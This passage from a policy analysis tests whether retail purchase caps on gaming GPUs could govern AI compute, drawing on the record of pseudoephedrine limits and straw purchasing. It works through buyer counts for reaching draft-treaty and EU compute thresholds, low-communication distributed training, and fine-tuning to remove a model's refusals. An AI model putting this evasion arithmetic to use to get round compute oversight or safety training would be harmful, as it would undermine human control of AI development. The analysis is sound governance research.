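Sales data from Tennessee give a rough idea of what the blocks achieved. In pharmacies with records for both years, sales of the medicine fell by about 2 percent between the first half of 2011 and the first half of 2012, when NPLEx became compulsory. The system blocked about the same amount. Unless a milder cold season caused the fall, the blocks reduced sales, but only slightly.

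### Buying within the limit for somebody else

Mattson and Anderson describe three ways in which people got round the caps. In what the police call exceedance smurfing, one person visits several shops and buys more in total than the law allows. A linked log stops this. In false-identification smurfing, one person buys under several names to keep each name within the limit. In group smurfing, which is straw purchasing in the strict sense, every buyer uses a true name and stays within the limit, so a log blocks none of the sales. It is illegal in Tennessee to buy the medicine for someone who will make methamphetamine with it, but a purchase record does not show why the customer wanted it.

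Banking has a similar problem, and bankers and investigators used "smurf" for people who carried cash to the bank before it became slang for buyers of cold medicine. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and structuring means breaking a larger sum into smaller deposits to avoid that report. It differs from straw purchasing in two ways. The $10,000 threshold triggers a report but doesn't limit how much a customer may deposit. Structuring is also a federal crime in itself, even if the money was obtained legally, and banks must report deposits that look arranged to avoid the threshold. Pharmacies have no comparable duty to look for customers who are buying together.

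Recruits are easy to find because the resale profit attracts people with little money. GAO reported that a box bought for $7 or less could be resold for between $30 and $100. The average box sold through NPLEx in 2011 held just under 2 grams, so a person could buy four a month without reaching 9 grams and clear between $92 and $372. Police told GAO that organizers recruited homeless people, the elderly, students and people with mental disabilities. The buyers were often users themselves, and producers paid them in methamphetamine. Some groups bought only for a relative's or friend's small lab, while others sold to brokers who supplied super labs in California.

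These prices also show that a cap can matter even when people get round it. The cap forced producers to pay between four and fourteen times the shop price for their main ingredient, though a user making small batches with the help of friends might pay almost nothing extra.

The caps were too loose to slow such groups much. Tennessee police flagged a driver's license as suspicious if, since 2005, its holder had bought more than the limit, been found at a methamphetamine lab, been caught with the drug in a traffic stop, or been investigated for methamphetamine-related activity. From January to June 2012, people using flagged licenses bought an average of 9.5 grams each, compared with 3 grams for everyone else, though the law allowed them 54 grams. Only 3,302 of the state's 481,023 buyers, less than 1 percent, bought 30 grams or more. Most of the suspicious medicine thus came from people well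 below the limit.

Together, flagged licenses accounted for 33 percent of the grams sold between January and September 2012, while blocks stopped about 3 percent of sales. This gap explains much of the disagreement over how much medicine was diverted. CHPA put diversion in Tennessee at 3 to 5 percent. That is roughly the share NPLEx blocked, so the estimate is right only if almost every purchase within the limit was legitimate. The state's methamphetamine task force put diversion at 30 to 70 percent. People with drug records also catch colds, so the flagged share could overstate diversion, but it also leaves out straw purchasers unknown to the police. The industry's figure is less believable because it excludes by definition the straw purchasing that the police were complaining about.

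### Eight people and seventy identities

In a 2012 Tennessee case, state and local police uncovered a group of at least eight people during a routine traffic stop. Over nine months, the group had used more than 70 false identity documents to buy more than 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. GAO reported that they had bought the maximum on each identity. The electronic log had blocked one purchase, of 2.4 grams.

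The obvious conclusion is that false documents defeated the system, and that better identity checks would fix it. But the arithmetic points elsewhere. Eight people buying 9 grams a month in their own names for nine months would have obtained

8 × 9 × 9 = 648 grams.

Using false identities gained the group about 16 grams more than its eight members could have bought with their own licenses. Even if the log had detected every forged document, they could have collected almost the same amount without being blocked, because the legal allowance was large enough when multiplied by the number of people willing to use it. A traffic stop exposed the group, although the log had already recorded its purchases.

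The advisory board of a national police initiative against methamphetamine told GAO that false identities had corrupted the databases so badly that prosecutors preferred to have eyewitnesses and surveillance before filing charges. Officials in all four states GAO visited that had electronic tracking said that investigating groups of straw purchasers took a lot of time because so many people were involved.

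### Lab counts after tracking began

GAO looked at the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest. It dates the start of tracking to 2006 in Oklahoma and Tennessee and to June 2008 in Kentucky. Freeman and colleagues extend the same police figures to 2014.

| Lab incidents | 2004 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 622 | 310 | 743 | 1,758 | 999 | 476 | 468 |
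| Oklahoma | 914 | 114 | 784 | 1,006 | 764 | 438 | 209 |
| Tennessee | 2,369 | 603 | 1,494 | 2,326 | 1,707 | 1,672 | 961 |
| United States | 24,155 | 6,951 | 12,971 | 13,530 | 13,441 | 12,050 | 9,338 |

In all three states, the count rose steeply while the logs were in use. Kentucky's roughly quadrupled, from 442 in 2008 to 1,758 in 2011, while the national count rose by about half. Mattson and Anderson compared tracking states with other states that had many labs and found no difference in the trend.

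The logs probably helped police find more labs, but to explain all of Kentucky's rise, they would have had to make police about four times as likely to find each lab. Several officials told GAO that they mostly found labs through informants, tip lines and traffic stops. States with severe problems were the most likely to adopt a log, so the comparison does not show that tracking made matters worse. But it does make it hard to argue that tracking alone held back straw purchasers.

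Sources disagree on whether meth lab incidents fell in the first year of Tennessee's stop-sale system. The DEA's database shows them falling from 2,326 in 2011 to 1,707 in 2012. WBBJ's *Pharmacy tracking doesn't decrease meth labs* reported that the Comptroller's office, using the state task force's figures, found an increase. The task force had counted only 1,687 incidents in 2011, the year cleanup money lapsed. Incidents stayed high in both series, so neither offers much support for the log.

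Kentucky supplied the most direct evidence that purchases within the limits were reaching labs. Jeffery Talbert and colleagues at the University of Kentucky used the log to compare each county's sales with the number of labs police found there in 2010. The university's summary, *UK Study Links Pseudoephedrine Sales and Methamphetamine Production* (2012), reports that sales varied 565-fold between counties and that counties with higher sales had significantly more labs. Rates of colds and allergies cannot plausibly vary that much. After adjusting for population, each additional 13 grams sold per 100 residents was associated with one more lab in the county. In a county of 20,000 people, that is 2,600 grams a year, which about 24 people could obtain by each buying the federal maximum every month.

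This is a correlation, and police may have searched harder where sales looked odd, but later work found the same link in Illinois and Louisiana. The log's main function is to compare each buyer with a limit, and no such comparison could reveal the pattern in the county totals.

### Tighter caps on the same log

Electronic logs also made a yearly cap practical. Kentucky limited each buyer to 24 grams a year from July 2012, and Tennessee to 28.8 grams from 2014. The federal rule allows about 108 grams a year, so an organizer in Kentucky would need four or five times as many recruits to collect the same amount. Under Tennessee's cap, the eight people in the 2012 case could have bought at most 230 grams a year in their own names.

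Sales per resident fell by 35 percent after Kentucky's change and 30 percent after Tennessee's. Lab incidents in Kentucky fell by 52 percent between 2012 and 2013, compared with 10 percent nationally. In Tennessee, they fell by 43 percent between 2013 and 2014, compared with 23 percent nationally. Freeman and colleagues conclude that the strictest annual limits brought the largest falls.

Their own figures do not support that. Oklahoma and West Virginia had generous annual limits of 60 and 48 grams, yet between 2012 and 2014 incidents fell by 73 percent in Oklahoma and 88 percent in West Virginia, compared with 53 percent in Kentucky. Large pharmacy chains in West Virginia and shops in two Tennessee counties had also moved to products that are harder to turn into methamphetamine, and several of these states had begun to block buyers with drug convictions. The evidence for the drop in sales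 is stronger. The drop suggests that a sizable part of the trade had depended on people buying far more in a year than the new limits allowed, as one would expect if straw purchasers were a substantial share of customers.

Arkansas had tracked sales electronically for years while its lab count climbed, reaching 824 in 2010. In 2011 it told pharmacists to decide, from what they knew of the customer, whether there was a real medical need before making a sale. Between 2009 and 2014, transactions fell from 975,060 to 120,435 and lab incidents from 671 to 43. The first year's drop in lab incidents coincided with a loss of cleanup money, but incidents kept falling after the money returned. Pharmacists' judgment seems to have reduced lab incidents when electronic tracking had not, but nearly nine in ten sales disappeared, and many of those must have been to people with nasal congestion.

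### Australia's Project STOP

Australia also tracks purchases electronically. Queensland pharmacies began using an online database called Project STOP in November 2005, and most of the country followed within a few years. Unlike NPLEx, it leaves the decision to the pharmacist. The pharmacist enters the customer's identification, and if that person has bought the medicine recently, the screen shows their purchases from the previous 100 days. The pharmacist can allow the sale, refuse it, or make a "safety sale", handing over the medicine to avoid a confrontation and recording the suspicion. Police also have access, and the Pharmacy Guild of Australia's *Project STOP* advertises that the system automatically maps the movements of suspected "pseudo-runners", the Australian term for people who collect the medicine for drug makers.

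More than 90 percent of Queensland's pharmacies were using the system by June 2008. According to Ferris, Devaney and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the utility of Project STOP in reducing pseudoephedrine diversion to clandestine laboratories*, suspicious buying later declined. The number of people making 21 or more purchases in a year peaked at 648 in 2010 and fell to 461 by 2013. Refusals and safety sales also fell after mid-2010.

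Lab detections in Queensland had been falling by about 1 percent a month before July 2008. They then rose by nearly 9 percent a month for a year, starting just after the system had reached almost every pharmacy, and stayed level until the end of 2013. Ferris and colleagues offer several possible explanations, whose effects they could not separate: medicine coming from other states, production methods that need no pseudoephedrine, better police training, and a shift towards more and smaller labs.

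*Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine* (Mazerolle, McGuffog and colleagues, 2016), a longer study, had a similarly weak result. It used monthly Queensland police records from 1996 to 2011. After the system began, incidents of methamphetamine production fell, but by an amount that could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). Incidents of supply rose significantly, and possession did not change. The paper nevertheless concluded that such systems can reduce production, which is more than its estimate supports.

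Western Australia made it compulsory to record pseudoephedrine requests in November 2010, after more than three years of voluntary recording. Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues (2016) analyzed nearly 2.6 million requests in *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*. Pharmacists refused 0.9 percent of them. Refusals had been growing by about 14 percent a year before the change, leveled off for some months, and then fell by about 20 percent a year. Total requests also declined slowly.

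Hattingh and colleagues read this as success in deterring suspicious buyers. It may be, but refusals would also fall if suspicious buyers had learned what the system checked for. Queensland's records give some reason to worry about that. Police there used an automatic flag for people who made too many purchases in a short period, and it identified 1,289 people over eight years. Ferris and colleagues instead counted purchases by year and found 3,149 cases of somebody making 21 or more. They suggested that some people had deliberately spread their purchases beyond the period the flag covered. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the yearly figure counts a person again for each year of heavy buying. Still, most of the heaviest buyers in the database do not seem to have triggered the flag.

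Ferris and colleagues set the yearly threshold by reasoning that an adult with four colds a year might need about ten boxes, then doubling that. At 720 milligrams in a typical box, 21 boxes come to about 15 grams a year. American federal law allows seven times as much, so a buyer Australian researchers would class as a suspected pseudo-runner could shop in most American states for years without a blocked sale.

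### Police use, and the search for linked buyers

Police valued the logs more as evidence than as a barrier. Officers in Tennessee described setting an NPLEx alert on a man they already suspected. The system e-mailed them when he bought the medicine, and they established that he had sold it to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi. An official in Iowa said that once investigators had a suspect, the records helped them estimate how much pseudoephedrine had gone into the drug, which matters at sentencing, and identify which shops to ask for video.

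Mattson and Anderson's survey shows the difference between these uses and the log's stated aim. Of the 104 Tennessee police and prosecutors who replied, about 70 percent used NPLEx at least sometimes and most thought it useful. But 65 percent had seen no change in their local lab problem since the system began, while 21 percent thought the problem had become less serious and 13 percent more serious. Pharmacists were much more optimistic, with 76 percent calling the system effective, perhaps because they saw the refused sales and not the labs. Only a third of the agencies replied, and the big chains, five of which made 87 percent of the state's sales, kept their pharmacists out of the survey, so its results are best read as the opinions of those who answered.

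To catch a straw-purchasing group from the records alone, investigators would have to look for links between buyers, such as purchases that repeatedly coincide in time and place, instead of checking one buyer at a time. The Kentucky county figures suggest that this signal exists. Ferris and colleagues called for a series of such algorithms to replace the single police flag. But none of the evaluations of NPLEx or Project STOP tested such a method. They evaluated systems that count purchases per identity.

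The number of flagged buyers would make it hard to find straw purchasers in the logs. In the first nine months of 2012, Tennessee police flagged 12 percent of the licenses used to buy decongestants. That was more than 57,000 licenses, based on at least 481,000 buyers, in a state where police found fewer than 2,000 meth labs a year. The flags came largely from earlier police contact, so they mostly identified people the police already knew about. A search for linked buyers would also pick up families and colleagues, who shop together and catch the same colds.

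So premise 2 fails for cold medicine as most states regulated it. Logs stopped individuals from exceeding a generous cap but did little to stop groups that recruited extra buyers. They worked better where the cap became so low that each recruit added little, or where the seller had to judge the customer's need.

Straw purchasing looks harder to deter for graphics cards. Straw purchasers want payment for an errand and a small risk, and that payment does not have to grow in proportion to the price of the goods. A margin of $23 to $93 multiplied the cost of a $7 box of decongestants, but it would add only 1 to 4 percent to the cost of a $2,500 card. Recruits would probably want more for handling so expensive an item, but even ten times as much would be a smaller percentage markup than illicit drug makers were paying.

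A GPU log would also give investigators less to search. Methamphetamine producers constantly need new supplies, so their buyers return often and build up a purchase history. A graphics card lasts for years, and someone who buys one for another person may appear in the log only once. But a card, unlike a tablet, has a serial number. If shops recorded it, which Micro Center reportedly does not do, investigators who found a card in the wrong place could trace it to the person who bought it.

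## How many small GPU purchases add up to a large AI system

A purchase limit on graphics cards can prevent harm only if the harmful uses of AI need more cards than the limit allows (premise 3). People use GPUs to run an AI model that somebody else has trained, to adapt such a model by training it a little further, or to train a new one from scratch. One card is enough to run or adapt a capable model, while training a large one from scratch takes thousands.

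### Running a model that someone else has trained

No cap could keep people from running Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8-27B, since each fits in compressed form on a single RTX 5090. Models of this size have improved quickly. According to Epoch AI, a leading open model small enough for one gaming card scored 18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, in October 2023, and another scored 74 percent by July 2025. GPT-4, then the best model anywhere, had scored 31 percent in June 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent in December 2024. On this test, at least, models that fit on a gaming card were about seven months behind the leading models.

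The largest open models are even closer to the best closed ones, but most do not fit on one card. The 748-billion-parameter model that Axel Labs ran would fill the memory of 16 RTX 5090s. Under a cap of one card a month, one buyer would need 16 months to buy them, and four buyers would need four months. But Axel Labs needed only one card because it kept the rest of the model in ordinary computer memory, which a limit on graphics cards would not cover. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models, in roughly 18 months. That is a conference speaker's guess, though the trend since 2023 makes it believable.

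Having only one card limits the amount of work a user can do more than the kind of work. At the 79 tokens a second that Axel Labs recorded, a card produces about 6.8 million tokens a day, or some five million words. That is enough for somebody writing scam messages or propaganda, but a cap would slow down somebody who wants to run hundreds of copies of an agent searching for software flaws. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) make a similar point about open models in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Anyone can download the weights, but running them at scale takes specialized hardware that sits mostly in large data centers and costs more than most people can pay.

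*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives another reason not to worry about small amounts of consumer computing. If legitimate developers protect their systems, malicious actors are unlikely to get the weights of powerful models, and a gaming card is not much use to them without the weights. This reasoning does not apply to open-weight models, because their weights are publicly available.

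### Adapting a model with one card or a few

Fine-tuning a model means continuing its training on new examples so that it behaves differently or knows more about one subject. Users can fine-tune an open model to remove the refusals its developer trained into it.

The amount of computing is easy to estimate. Training on one token takes about six operations for each parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. The total is therefore

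operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists a peak of 209.5 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Real programs run slower because the chip often has to wait for data, so it is reasonable to assume half the peak, about 105 trillion. Adapting a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, perhaps 800 novels' worth of text, takes 6 × 27 billion × 100 million, or about 1.6 × 10^19, operations. At the assumed speed, one card would take a little under two days.

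Memory is the tighter constraint, because ordinary training takes several times more memory than storing the weights alone. To reduce the memory needed, developers commonly compress the model's weights, freeze them, and train a small set of added weights. This takes longer than the estimate above and changes the model less than full training does, but it is enough for many purposes.

The same gap between adapting and building exists for larger models. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens, then turned it into a chat assistant with another 14.8 billion, just over 1 percent as many. Premise 3 therefore fails for adapting small models and is weak for adapting large ones.

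### Counting the buyers

For training from scratch, the number of cards matters. A purchase limit turns a number of cards into a number of people:

buyers = cards needed ÷ (cards allowed per month × months)

A useful first target is the cluster limit in a proposed treaty far stricter than any law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts the treaty to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans. Governments would have to put every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in declared, monitored facilities. A cluster exceeds this limit if its chips together can do more than 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second or have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

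The draft does not exempt gaming cards. It defines AI chips to include GPUs and any other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, and it regulates clusters by their total capacity. Smaller sets of chips may stay where they are, unmonitored, as long as nobody combines them into a larger cluster. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to detect such combining, and Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent.

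The RTX 5090 peaks at 419 trillion operations a second on the treaty's 16-bit measure, according to HMC Tech. This is double its BF16 speed because the card keeps its running totals less precisely. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page supports the number. It advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations a second, a figure that assumes four-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. Dividing by four for the number size and by two for the shortcut gives 419.

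One card is therefore 0.42 H100-equivalents, and 38 cards exceed the compute threshold, since 38 × 419 = 15,922. Using the lower BF16 speed gives nearly the same answer, because 41 cards with 32 gigabytes each exceed the memory threshold. Three cards in one sale would exceed one H100-equivalent and fall under the suggested sales monitoring, but two would not.

Under a cap of one card a month, 38 people could buy the 38 cards in one month, seven people in six months, four in a year, and one person in 38 months. At $2,500 each, the cards would cost $95,000, compared with about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because very few individuals own that much hardware, but someone could buy the equivalent in gaming cards for about a fifth of the price.

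Small clusters are hard to find, so they did not set the line lower. They think governments could easily locate data centers with 100,000 chips and could probably locate those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. They doubt that monitoring home computers is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". A retail purchase limit would apply in the range they chose not to cover.

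The line makes more sense next to the treaty's limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half of their eight-bit speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Thirty-eight gaming cards, each running at 105 trillion operations a second, would take about a month for the smaller total and about eight years for the larger.

The second target is a run of 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computing than that poses systemic risk, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice as much. One RTX 5090 at the assumed speed does 3.3 × 10^21 operations in a year, so the run needs

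10^25 ÷ (3.3 × 10^21) ≈ 3,000 cards running for a year.

The same calculation for the treaty's training thresholds gives the following numbers, with each buyer taking one card a month for a year.

| Operations | What the figure marks | Cards running for a year | Buyers | Cost of cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins under the draft treaty | 3 | 1 | $7,500 |
| 10^23 | Treaty's ban on further training of existing models | 30 | 3 | $75,000 |
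| 10^24 | Treaty's ban on training from scratch | 300 | 25 | $750,000 |
| 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk in the EU | 3,000 | 250 | $7.5 million |

If the cards reached half of their 419-trillion peak instead, every card count in the table would halve. The table also assumes that the cards lose no performance when they work together, which is far too optimistic for gaming cards in different buildings. It leaves out the host computers, cooling and electricity. At 575 watts each, 3,000 cards draw 1.7 megawatts.

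Even so, the cap would not stop the 10^25 run. Somebody who can spend $7.5 million on cards can also pay 250 straw purchasers, and the money, power supply and engineering are all harder to find than the recruits. In the first two rows, one to three people are enough, so the cap hardly matters.

### Why cards pile up and pills do not

Congress wrote the decongestant cap for a product that people use up, but a graphics card bought in January still works in December and can be used alongside cards bought since.

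The eight people in the Tennessee case could have bought 648 grams of pseudoephedrine in nine months without exceeding the limit. If their customers were cooking it as it arrived, little would have been left at the end. Eight people who each bought one graphics card a month for nine months would own 72 working cards, and they would have crossed the draft treaty's line in the fifth month.

The computing grows even faster than the collection, because the first cards work while the later ones arrive. If n buyers each add c cards at the start of every month, then after m months the cards have done

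n × c × m(m + 1) ÷ 2

card-months of work. Over two years, at one card a month, that comes to 300 card-months for each buyer. The 10^25 run needs about 36,300, so 121 buyers could supply it in two years. If they bought for one year and started computing only in the second, they would need about 250. With cold medicine, doubling the time only doubles the total. With cards, it roughly quadruples the work done.

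Cards do wear out and fall behind newer ones, and Scher and colleagues put the usual working life of an AI chip at only a few years. But if a card lasts five years, someone who buys one a month ends up with a steady stock of 60. A cap suited to GPUs would cover years instead of 30 days. With one card allowed every three years, the 10^25 run would need 3,000 buyers instead of 250, just as Kentucky's yearly cap on decongestants multiplied the number of recruits an organizer needed. Such a cap would also make it harder for people to replace broken cards.

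Cards can also be resold, and a purchase log records only the first buyer, so tracking current owners would require a registry. Resale lowers the cost of a large project too. A decongestant tablet is used up, but a graphics card can be sold after a training run, so the project's net cost is the card's loss in value plus electricity. When Ethereum, then the main cryptocurrency produced ("mined") with graphics cards, stopped using miners in September 2022, they sold large numbers of used cards. A limit on new sales would not have covered those used cards.

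### When shops rationed graphics cards

Retailers have already limited purchases of graphics cards to share out scarce stock fairly. During the cryptocurrency boom of early 2018, Nvidia's online shop sold each customer no more than two cards, and the company urged retailers to put gamers ahead of miners.

The RTX 3080 went on sale in September 2020 at $699, with a limit of one per customer in Nvidia's shop. It sold out almost immediately, partly because resellers used bots that could order faster than people. Nvidia apologized, canceled hundreds of orders by hand and added a CAPTCHA. For much of the following year, the card sold on eBay for around twice its list price.

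Shops then changed their methods. In January 2021, the online retailer Newegg began a lottery that gave winners a short time to buy. Micro Center sold cards over the counter, and Best Buy handed out numbered tickets at its stores. These methods made automated buying harder, but a reseller can enter a lottery or stand in a queue like anyone else. When the RTX 5090 was scarce in early 2025, Nvidia invited people with established accounts to buy one each. That was closer to Arkansas's requirement that pharmacists judge the customer than to a simple cap.

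Nobody appears to have evaluated the one-per-customer rules on graphics cards the way economists evaluated the decongestant laws, so resale prices are the main evidence. They suggest that the rules did not keep cards away from buyers who would pay more. Shops did not share records, and an online account is poor proof of identity. A law requiring identity checks and a purchase log linked across shops would stop one person from buying through twenty accounts, but it would not stop twenty people from each reselling a card, which is legal and earned several hundred dollars a card at 2021 prices. Miners built farms of hundreds of cards during the same shortage, and many of them bought in bulk from distributors.

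### Training on scattered machines

Three thousand cards in 250 homes don't make a supercomputer, because the internet connections between them are too slow for ordinary training. In ordinary training, each chip works on its own batch of text and produces a gradient, a list with one proposed adjustment for every parameter. The chips then average their gradients and apply the result before any of them starts the next batch. For a 72-billion-parameter model, a gradient in 16-bit numbers is 144 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link in a data center moves that in about three seconds, while an internet connection that uploads 110 megabits a second needs nearly three hours.

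Low-communication training gets round this by exchanging updates only occasionally. In DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, each of M groups of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains alone for a fixed number of steps. The groups then compare how far their copies have moved:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = θ_old − α × Δ

θ_old is the model at the start of the round, θ_m is group m's copy at the end, and α sets how much of the average change Δ to apply. All the groups begin the next round from θ_new. Google's version also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which gives noticeably better models than plain averaging. Exchanging updates every 30 steps instead of every step cuts traffic thirtyfold, and compressing them cuts it further. Kryś and colleagues report reductions of up to 500-fold.

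Covenant-72B used a refinement of this. Each group sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in its update, rounded to two bits each. It added what it had left out to its next update, so the information was delayed rather than lost. A round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

The method wastes some computing, which matters for gaming cards. The groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so averaging their changes works less well the longer the groups train alone and the more groups there are. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled large training runs spread over many small sites and found them feasible but less efficient.

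Memory is a harder limit, since every group must hold the whole model. A standard training method stores up to 16 bytes per parameter, four each for the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At that rate, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 1,152 gigabytes, the memory of 36 RTX 5090s, which must be connected by fast links. A single RTX 5090 has room to train a model of about two billion parameters. Memory-saving techniques raise that figure, but it stays far below the size of the leading models.

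A crowd of people with one card each can therefore pool their computing far more easily than their memory. They could split one model across several homes, but the machines would then have to exchange intermediate results at every step, and low-communication training was meant to avoid such frequent exchanges. Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether communication can be reduced similarly when a model is split this way. Using the crowd's computing to train a small model doesn't help much either. By the six-operations rule, using 10^25 operations to train a model with two billion parameters would require about 830 trillion tokens, more than 700 times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on.

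Home computers also drop out, slow down and lose their connections. Earlier versions of DiLoCo made every group of chips wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes the wait. Each group keeps training while a central program collects updates from the groups that have reported, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends the result back. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single tightly linked system did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for 16 separate groups.

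Google designed this method for its own data centers, where each group is a large cluster with fast internal links, so it may not make a network of gamers much more practical. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to adopt any such improvement quickly and keep their lead, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be without reducing how many a run needs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers it unlikely that anyone will ever be able to train very powerful models, by the standards of the time, across large numbers of home computers. A forecast that far ahead is uncertain, but no public project has yet come close to doing so.

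### What public projects have trained

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained over the internet on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s. The chips were busy about 82 percent of the time. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, was also trained over the internet, on 1.2 trillion tokens. Both projects admitted only approved participants.

Lidin and colleagues let anyone help train Covenant-72B and paid contributors through a blockchain. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 32.7 for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2 for Consilience. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6. So by 2026 a group of strangers could match a leading open model from 2023 on this test.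 That is impressive but well short of the state of the art. By the six-operations rule, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twentieth of 10^25.

The largest public run of this kind was open to anyone, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight B200 data-center GPUs. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, so every participant would have been running a covered cluster under Scher and colleagues' treaty. Matching that much memory would take 48 RTX 5090s. A retail limit on gaming cards would not have affected this run.

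Folding@home, a project in which volunteers pool their gaming cards to simulate how proteins fold, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. That is more than 90 times the number in the 10^25 calculation. Its work splits into pieces that hardly need to communicate, so its size is weak evidence that a similar pool could train a large AI model. But it is an example of a large pool that formed without straw purchasers. If 280,000 people each own one card and choose to join a project, no buyer has exceeded a purchase limit and the purchase logs contain nothing unusual.

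Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one organization coordinates chips in several places, while in decentralized training many contributors take part with no central organizer. At best, a purchase limit targets only the first. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups working on decentralized methods had raised about $145 million, so investors are funding the second even if its models still trail.

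### The stockpiling forecast

Before 2025, IAPS simulated what would happen if Chinese actors tried to collect as many high-end gaming cards as they could by 2035. In its baseline scenario, the buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking tighter American export rules. In a second scenario, they invest massively, which IAPS considered implausible because Washington would react. In a third, better enforcement pushes part of the trade into smuggling.

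IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, within ten years, and that better policy could cut that number to about a third. The cards could be used to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. But they would provide at most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from China's own AI chips, so the effort would make sense mainly if domestic production fell short of expectations.

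By the buyer formula, collecting 300,000 cards in ten years would take 2,500 people each buying one card a month. But the importers in these scenarios would buy from distributors, so a retail purchase limit would not apply to them.

One part of the forecast is out of date. Nobody needs a stockpile of GPUs to reproduce GPT-4 any longer, because the open models that ran on one gaming card by mid-2025 were already well ahead of its 2023 version on Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now trail the closed frontier by only a few months. IAPS's expectation that data-center GPUs would remain much better for training large models has held up better, judging by the hardware that the builders of Covenant-72B asked participants to supply.

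Premise 3 is therefore true only for training a large model from scratch, and it becomes less true each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations and 3,000 cards to train today would take about 340 cards in two years and 37 in four. Four people each buying one card a month could get 37 cards within a year. The leading laboratories would have newer systems by then, which might help defend against the older ones. But a law meant to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach would have to keep lowering its cap, and the cap could not go below one card.

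## Displacement: where restricted buyers go instead

Even for someone who needs more cards than a purchase limit allows, the limit matters only if the shop is the one practical source of computing power, as Premise 4 assumes. Otherwise, the limit may displace the buyer to another source.

A restricted activity can move in four ways. In displacement by source, people get the same item from a different supplier, as methamphetamine producers did when they paid straw purchasers for decongestants. In displacement by place, people move the activity somewhere the rule does not apply. In displacement by method, they reach the same end with less of the restricted item, or none. In displacement by product, they switch to something else that serves the purpose.

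A control can lose ground to displacement and still do good. Suppose a limit removes an amount L from the restricted channel and, because of the limit, an extra amount S arrives by other routes. The share displaced is

d = S ÷ L

and the real reduction is L × (1 − d). If d is 0.3, the limit still removes 70 percent of what it seemed to remove. If d is 1, only the route has changed. It can even exceed 1, when people find a better supplier than the one they lost. S includes only the growth that the limit caused, because supply that would have grown anyway is not displacement. That condition is hard to check, and much of the argument over the drug record turns on it.

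### Buying across the state line

Mississippi required a prescription for the medicine, but neighboring states continued to sell it without one. Records GAO obtained from the electronic logs in Louisiana, Alabama and Tennessee include more than 172,000 purchases by people using Mississippi identification. Police officers told federal analysts in 2011 that groups of straw purchasers had moved to pharmacies in those three states.

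These figures allow a rough estimate of d. Packages of pseudoephedrine sold or prescribed in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, so L is about 558,000 a year. A purchase is usually one box. If all 172,000 purchases had happened in one year, and only because of the rule, they would have replaced about 31 percent of the loss. The Louisiana log had been running since June 2010 and Alabama's since January 2011, so the true yearly figure is lower, perhaps half that. On the other hand, the count is incomplete for Tennessee, which joined only in January 2012, and for Arkansas, which kept its own log. Some people near the border must also have shopped on the other side before the rule, but no records show how many. Still, most of the drop in Mississippi's sales was probably a real fall in purchases rather than a shift to neighboring states.

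But the estimate covers everyone who bought the medicine, and meth producers had far more reason to travel than people with colds. Police in Mississippi told GAO that many of the labs they still found were using pseudoephedrine from other states.

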